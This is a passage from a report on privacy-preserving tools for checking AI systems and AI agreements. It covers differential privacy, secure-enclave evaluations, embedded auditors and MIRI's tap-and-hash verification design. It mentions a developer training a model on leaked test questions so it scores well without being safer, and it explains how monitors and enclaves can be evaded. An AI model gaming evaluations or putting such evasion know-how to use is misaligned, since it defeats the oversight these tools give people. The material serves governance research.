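In 2025, Google released VaultGemma, a language model with a billion parameters that it trained in this way from the start. According to Google's technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), ε is at most 2, with a tiny allowance for cases where the bound fails. The guarantee covers each sequence of 1,024 tokens (roughly, word fragments), so it is weaker for someone whose details appear in many sequences.

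The developers gave VaultGemma the openings of about a million training passages, and it never reproduced the rest, even approximately. Every earlier Gemma model had memorised a detectable amount of its training data. But VaultGemma scored 11 per cent on a trivia test, against 40 per cent for Gemma 3 1B, a model of similar size trained without the noise. Some of that gap may come from Gemma 3's newer training methods. The developers compare VaultGemma's usefulness to that of non-private models from about five years earlier.

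Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, measured how much accuracy language models lose under differential privacy. They had models write encyclopedia articles and used an automated checker to compare each claim with the real article. On science topics, the checker found support for 39.5 per cent of VaultGemma's claims and 50.4 per cent of Gemma 3 1B's. GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model that could not have seen any of the articles, scored 39.1 per cent.

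Another of their experiments helps explain the result. They trained the smaller GPT-2 on invented facts, going through the data 15 times. Without noise, it learned facts that appeared once per pass. At ε = 30 a fact had to appear 60 times per pass, and at ε = 13 or below even 60 times wasn't enough. A model that can't depend much on any one document will miss a private address that appears in only one place, and an obscure scientific finding too. Ramesh and colleagues found that such models often fill these gaps with false statements.

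Google doesn't appear to have released a successor to VaultGemma in 2026. In June, Sinha, one of VaultGemma's developers, gave a talk on a narrower use of differential privacy, adapting an existing model to a company's own data (*Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice*, 2026). This protects the company's data but not the text used in the original training, a limitation the VaultGemma report had warned about.

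### Which remedy fits the bundling problem

Researchers disagree about which of these tools addresses bundling. Schwermer and colleagues say that input privacy, which includes secret sharing, homomorphic encryption and federated learning, addresses the copy problem. They say that output privacy, mainly differential privacy, addresses the bundling problem. Trask and colleagues combine tools, including input privacy and input verification, to unbundle information.

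The survey's view follows from its broad definition of bundling, which includes working backwards from a result to the data behind it. In one of its examples, researchers identified some users in a set of Netflix film ratings by comparing the ratings with public reviews. Output privacy is the right remedy for that kind of leak, as it is for the totals of 400 and 399. But the hospitals also need input privacy, because adding noise to the total doesn't hide the three counts from whoever adds them up.

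The survey's other example, a cashier who checks a customer's identity card, fits its classification badly. The remedy there is selective disclosure, as with the driving licence at the bar. Differential privacy would add noise to the one fact the cashier needs. At ε = 1, a card that showed whether the customer is over 18 would have to be wrong about 27 per cent of the time.

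## Checking AI systems and AI agreements without exposing secrets

Unlike the hospitals, which all wanted the right total, an AI developer may profit from a wrong answer, so anyone checking the developer needs evidence. That evidence comes bundled with the developer's secrets, including its training methods, its records of what users typed, and the model's weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) notes that the most advanced commercial models cost tens of millions of dollars to train, and that concern about stolen weights now extends to national security.

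The checker also has secrets to protect, because questions that test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon may contain dangerous knowledge. Even harmless questions lose their value if the developer sees them, because it could train the model on them, deliberately or by accident, and the model would then score well without being safer.

### What an outsider can learn by asking questions

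Bluemke and colleagues argue that this is the data privacy problem with a model in place of the patient records. Outside scrutiny of a model resembles federated learning because the researcher's test is sent to the model and only the results come back. The same tools could let the maker of a therapy app check the quality of its model's replies without reading users' conversations, or let someone reporting an AI accident prove that they work at the company without giving their name. Bluemke and colleagues saw a need for this kind of proof when many unverified screenshots of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, some of them faked, appeared on Twitter.

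They also write that "API access solves the copy and bundling problems". An API lets outside programs send prompts to a model and receive its replies. The developer keeps the weights, sets rules for use, and can withdraw access if the model turns out to be dangerous.

Auditing a model through an API works when the auditor only needs to know how the model replies to a given prompt. Many audits need other facts, such as what data the developer trained the model on. Auditors usually get only public APIs and rarely see training data, code or documentation, according to *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI*. A company that builds its own API also decides which audits the API allows, and can refuse others as too expensive, according to *Privacy-preserving third-party audits on Unreleased Digital Assets with PySyft*, a case study on the UK government's website. An API also doesn't protect the evaluator's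 secrets, because the developer receives the prompts.

A 2023 audit of the video site Dailymotion gave outside researchers more than API access. The researchers wrote their analysis code using made-up data with the same structure as the company's records. Dailymotion reviewed the code and ran it on the real records using OpenMined's PySyft software, and the researchers received only the results, with differential privacy applied. Beers and Toner (2025) report in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* that the researchers found the site's recommendations did not disproportionately amplify highly suggestive videos. Dailymotion could still read the researchers' code and reject any question. Beers and Toner therefore suggest laws that would require companies to accept important research they would rather decline.

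### How a secure enclave hides both sides' secrets

An evaluator with secret questions needs to run them somewhere neither side can see inside. A secure enclave, which is a sealed area of a chip, can provide this. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* explains that an enclave encrypts data before storing it in memory and decrypts it only when a computation needs it. Even someone who controls the rest of the computer should see only encrypted data.

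Both sides also need to know which program is running inside. In a process called attestation, the chip takes a fingerprint of each layer of software as it loads, from the firmware up, and signs the list with a secret key that nobody can extract. Each side compares the signed fingerprints with those of the software it approved and sends its secrets only if they match. Because the evidence comes from the chip, neither side has to trust whoever operates the computer, as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, points out in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*.

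In 2024 OpenMined tried this with the AI company Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute, now called the AI Security Institute. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, describe the procedure:

1. Anthropic put a model on its own server, and the institute put a set of biology questions on another. Each also supplied a mock version of its material.
2. A researcher wrote the evaluation code using the mock versions. The code came with rules about how it could use the real material and who would receive the results.
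3. Both organisations reviewed and signed the code, and could check the enclave's attestation for themselves.
4. The model and the questions travelled over encrypted channels to an enclave on an Nvidia H100 chip in Microsoft's cloud. The enclave ran the code, sent the results to the researcher and shut down, erasing what was left.

The certificates proved that the enclave had run only the code both sides approved. They could not show that the code was a good test, or that Anthropic's customers were using the model that had been tested. The second gap is a case of the edit problem. To address it, Bluemke and colleagues propose a public registry of audited models, along with cryptographic evidence that a user's answers come from the registered model.

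Beers and Toner report that the evaluation took under two hours once the model and questions were in the enclave. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in more detail that agreeing on the computation and running it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on the same call. Moving the material, running the code and returning the results took only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. People spent the other 96 per cent of the time reaching agreement, which suggests that approval could slow such tests more than encryption does.

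The trial put no real secrets at risk, because the model was GPT-2, which OpenAI had published in 2019, and the questions were five rows from a public data set. Anthropic could also read the institute's evaluation code, and the researcher could see the model's architecture. The trial therefore tested a procedure but did not show that an enclave could handle a frontier model.

### The first test with real secrets

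In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced that outsiders had tested one of its proprietary models, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, with confidential questions inside an enclave (Isaac, Messing and Lum, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, 2026). AVERI, an institute that promotes standards for AI audits, ran the first evaluation with unreleased prompts from the benchmarking group MLCommons. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then ran another with its own prompts. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluators could not see the model's weights, and Google could not see the prompts or the model's responses. The technical report, *Double Blind Evals* (2026), describes the pilot as probably the first to protect both a company's frontier-class weights and another organisation's closed benchmark.

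This is much stronger evidence than the GPT-2 trial, because each side had something to lose. But Flash-Lite is a small, inexpensive model, and Google has released newer generations. The largest models run across many chips, and Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues warn that the timing of messages between those chips could leak information about the model. They expect the encryption itself to slow the model only slightly, by less than 5 per cent on a single chip.

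Secrecy on both sides also makes results harder to dispute. A developer that can't read the questions can't tell whether a poor score reflects a dangerous model or badly written questions. The two sides could agree in advance to let a third party inspect a sample of the questions, but that party would then learn part of the test.

Both sides must also trust the chip. In the GPT-2 trial, Nvidia and Microsoft ran the services that checked the attestation. Others could run them, but the parties would still have to trust those operators, so some of the recursive oversight problem remains. Researchers have repeatedly found weaknesses in enclaves. *Attestable Audits* (2025) notes that attestation identifies the firmware and software in use, which lets the parties reject versions with known flaws.

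For a company and an evaluator in the same legal system, this may be good enough. They can choose a chip maker that neither has much reason to suspect, and sue if something goes wrong. Commercial use is also growing. Microsoft offers a service that runs language models inside enclaves and publishes which versions of the model and software it has approved, according to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026).

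### Letting people inside

An enclave can run only checks that someone can write as a program. Finding out whether a company follows its own safety procedures, or ignored a warning from its staff, usually takes interviews and internal documents. In late 2026, two leading developers began letting outside evaluators in to look into such questions.

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six staff of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, would have access similar to employees'. It compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact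 confidential information and ask for delays.

This approach again relies on a trusted third party, and readers also have to trust the evaluators' account of evidence they can't see. Evaluators can limit that problem by marking each conclusion that depends on nonpublic evidence, so readers know which ones they must take on trust. METR tried to do this in *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), an earlier review of an Anthropic risk report. METR had read five passages that Anthropic removed from the public version and had received answers to more than two dozen questions.

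Redaction is hard to judge from outside because a company can use its right to redact to protect a trade secret or to hide an embarrassing finding, and the published page looks the same in both cases. *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026), from the think tank Brookings, asks the broader question of how to ensure that access for AI evaluation produces useful results.

### Why agreements between states are harder

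Rival states have no shared court and little reason to trust each other's inspectors. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that the main obstacle to limiting weapons is a trade-off in monitoring. Monitoring has to reveal enough to show that a state is complying, but what it reveals may also make the state easier to attack. An inspector who counts missiles, for instance, learns where they are. If no level of monitoring is both informative enough and safe enough, the states keep arming, even when both would prefer a deal. Coe and Vaynman found this trade-off in the Cold War, in the arms competition between the world wars, and in Iraq after the Gulf War.

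Technology with both civilian and military uses can make the trade-off worse. In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that inspection must be more intrusive when military use is hard to distinguish from civilian use. The more deeply the technology is built into the economy and the armed forces, they add, the more unrelated secrets intrusive inspection exposes. AI looks difficult on both counts, because the same chips can be used for a chatbot and for military planning, and one data centre may hold the secrets of thousands of businesses.

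States could measure only something coarse, such as the total computing power used to train a model. That would expose few secrets but verify very little. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a June 2026 MIRI working paper by Cankaya, gives examples of rules that can't be checked from such totals. One is that developers may run only approved models. Another bans certain uses, such as fraud or covert influence campaigns, even with an approved model. To check rules like these, the verifier needs evidence about individual computations, the information the prover most wants to hide.

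### MIRI's design, step by step

Cankaya's solution is to record everything and show the verifier almost none of it:

1. **Record.** Devices called network taps copy all the traffic that enters or leaves a group of AI servers, including prompts and replies.
2. **Commit.** The taps hash the traffic and send only the hashes to the verifier. The prover receives an identical copy of this signal and recomputes the hashes, to make sure that the taps send out nothing else. The prover keeps the traffic itself, or a way to reproduce it.
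3. **Challenge.** Later, the verifier picks some of the hashes at random. The prover has to produce the traffic behind them.
4. **Evaluate.** The traffic goes into a sealed environment inside the prover's data centre. At least three separate computer systems work there, one trusted by the prover, one by the verifier and one by a third party. Each checks the traffic against the hashes, reruns the AI computation to see whether it gives the recorded result, and looks for violations.
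5. **Release.** The systems compare their verdicts, and a result leaves only if they agree. If they find no violation, the verifier may receive nothing more than the list of hashes they checked.

The hashes serve as commitments, which stop the prover from inventing an innocent record after learning what the verifier wants to see. Random selection reduces the number of computations the verifier has to check. If a fraction *p* of computations break the rules and the verifier checks *n* of them, the chance of catching at least one violation is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If one computation in 1,000 breaks the rules, a sample of 1,000 has a 63 per cent chance of including a violation, and a sample of 3,000 has a 95 per cent chance. Cankaya expects the system to screen millions of computations a day. At one million a day, it would have a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one violation within a month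 even if only one computation in 10 million broke the rules.

These figures assume that the traffic passed through a tap and that the evaluation detects any violation in the traffic it checks. They also matter only to a state that wants to avoid being caught. Cankaya assumes a "covert adversary", which would like to cheat but also wants to remain in the agreement, so it loses if it is exposed even once. A state willing to break the agreement openly can switch the taps off, which the other side would notice.

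Rerunning a computation takes fast AI chips, which are too complicated for either side to inspect fully. Cankaya therefore separates the fast chip from a small, simple device that checks its work. The device gives the chip the inputs but withholds the prover's claimed result, so a compromised chip can't copy the expected answer.

The design still leaks a little information, because a verifier's machine could deliberately disagree with the others, and the resulting failure would carry one bit out of the sealed environment. Cankaya proposes an agreed limit on such failures, similar to a privacy budget.

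The complete record poses a larger risk. Cankaya wants inspectors to be able to rerun old evidence through better software, which makes cheating harder because the cheater can't know what future software will detect. But the same record could also be used to answer almost any question about what the prover's servers did, including questions unrelated to the agreement. Both sides would have to sign the screening software before it runs, which protects the prover only as long as it can refuse a new question without looking guilty.

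*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, describes the alternative of checking computations in a neutral data centre. Neither side would have to work inside its rival's building, but the prover would have to send its secrets to the centre, and both sides would have to agree on who guards it. By contrast, in the design in Cankaya's paper, confidential data never leaves the monitored site, even encrypted, so the verifier has to protect its own equipment on the prover's territory.

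### How ready the tools are

More than 100 researchers and engineers met in May 2026 to discuss how outsiders could verify claims about AI systems without unrestricted access to them, according to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026). The main tools are at very different stages:

| Tool | Progress by late 2026 | Main obstacle between rival states |
|---|---|---|
| Secure enclaves | Companies sell the service, and Google's pilot protected real secrets on both sides | Both states must trust the chip and its maker |
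| Recomputation | Software called Verde gets identical language-model results on several types of Nvidia chip | Ordinary AI computations can give slightly different results on different hardware |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | Cankaya would use them in place of the sealed environment if they mature | They are not yet practical for this task |
| Network taps | Stock exchanges and telecoms companies already use ordinary versions | Engineers still have to build and attack-test a version that can withstand a hostile state |
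| Radio and sound sensors | Cankaya would use them to detect hidden signals leaving the servers | An alarm reveals few secrets but can't show what a computation was for |

Scher and Thiergart, also of MIRI, doubted in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) that current hardware is secure enough for use between rival states. Experience with nuclear weapons supports their doubt. Cankaya notes that arms control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips. A manufacturer can hide a change in a chip so well that even an electron microscope will probably miss it.

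MIRI's design doesn't need a chip that both sides trust. Each side has to trust only its own computers and simple optical components, such as a splitter made of two fused glass fibres, which either side can examine under a microscope. Most of the parts already exist, but nobody has built the whole system. Cankaya's target is a system that states could install in weeks or months, at less than 10 per cent of the cost of the hardware it monitors. Cankaya presents the paper as a draft for experts to correct, and leaves open basic questions such as how to install the taps securely.

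It also leaves open what should happen after an alarm. A hash mismatch could come from cheating, a software bug or a cosmic ray. If a state can blame every mismatch on a malfunction, the threat of detection deters much less. The agreement will soon collapse, though, if its rival treats every malfunction as cheating. Before the agreement starts, the two sides would need to measure how often false alarms occur and settle how much more the prover must reveal when an alarm can't be explained.
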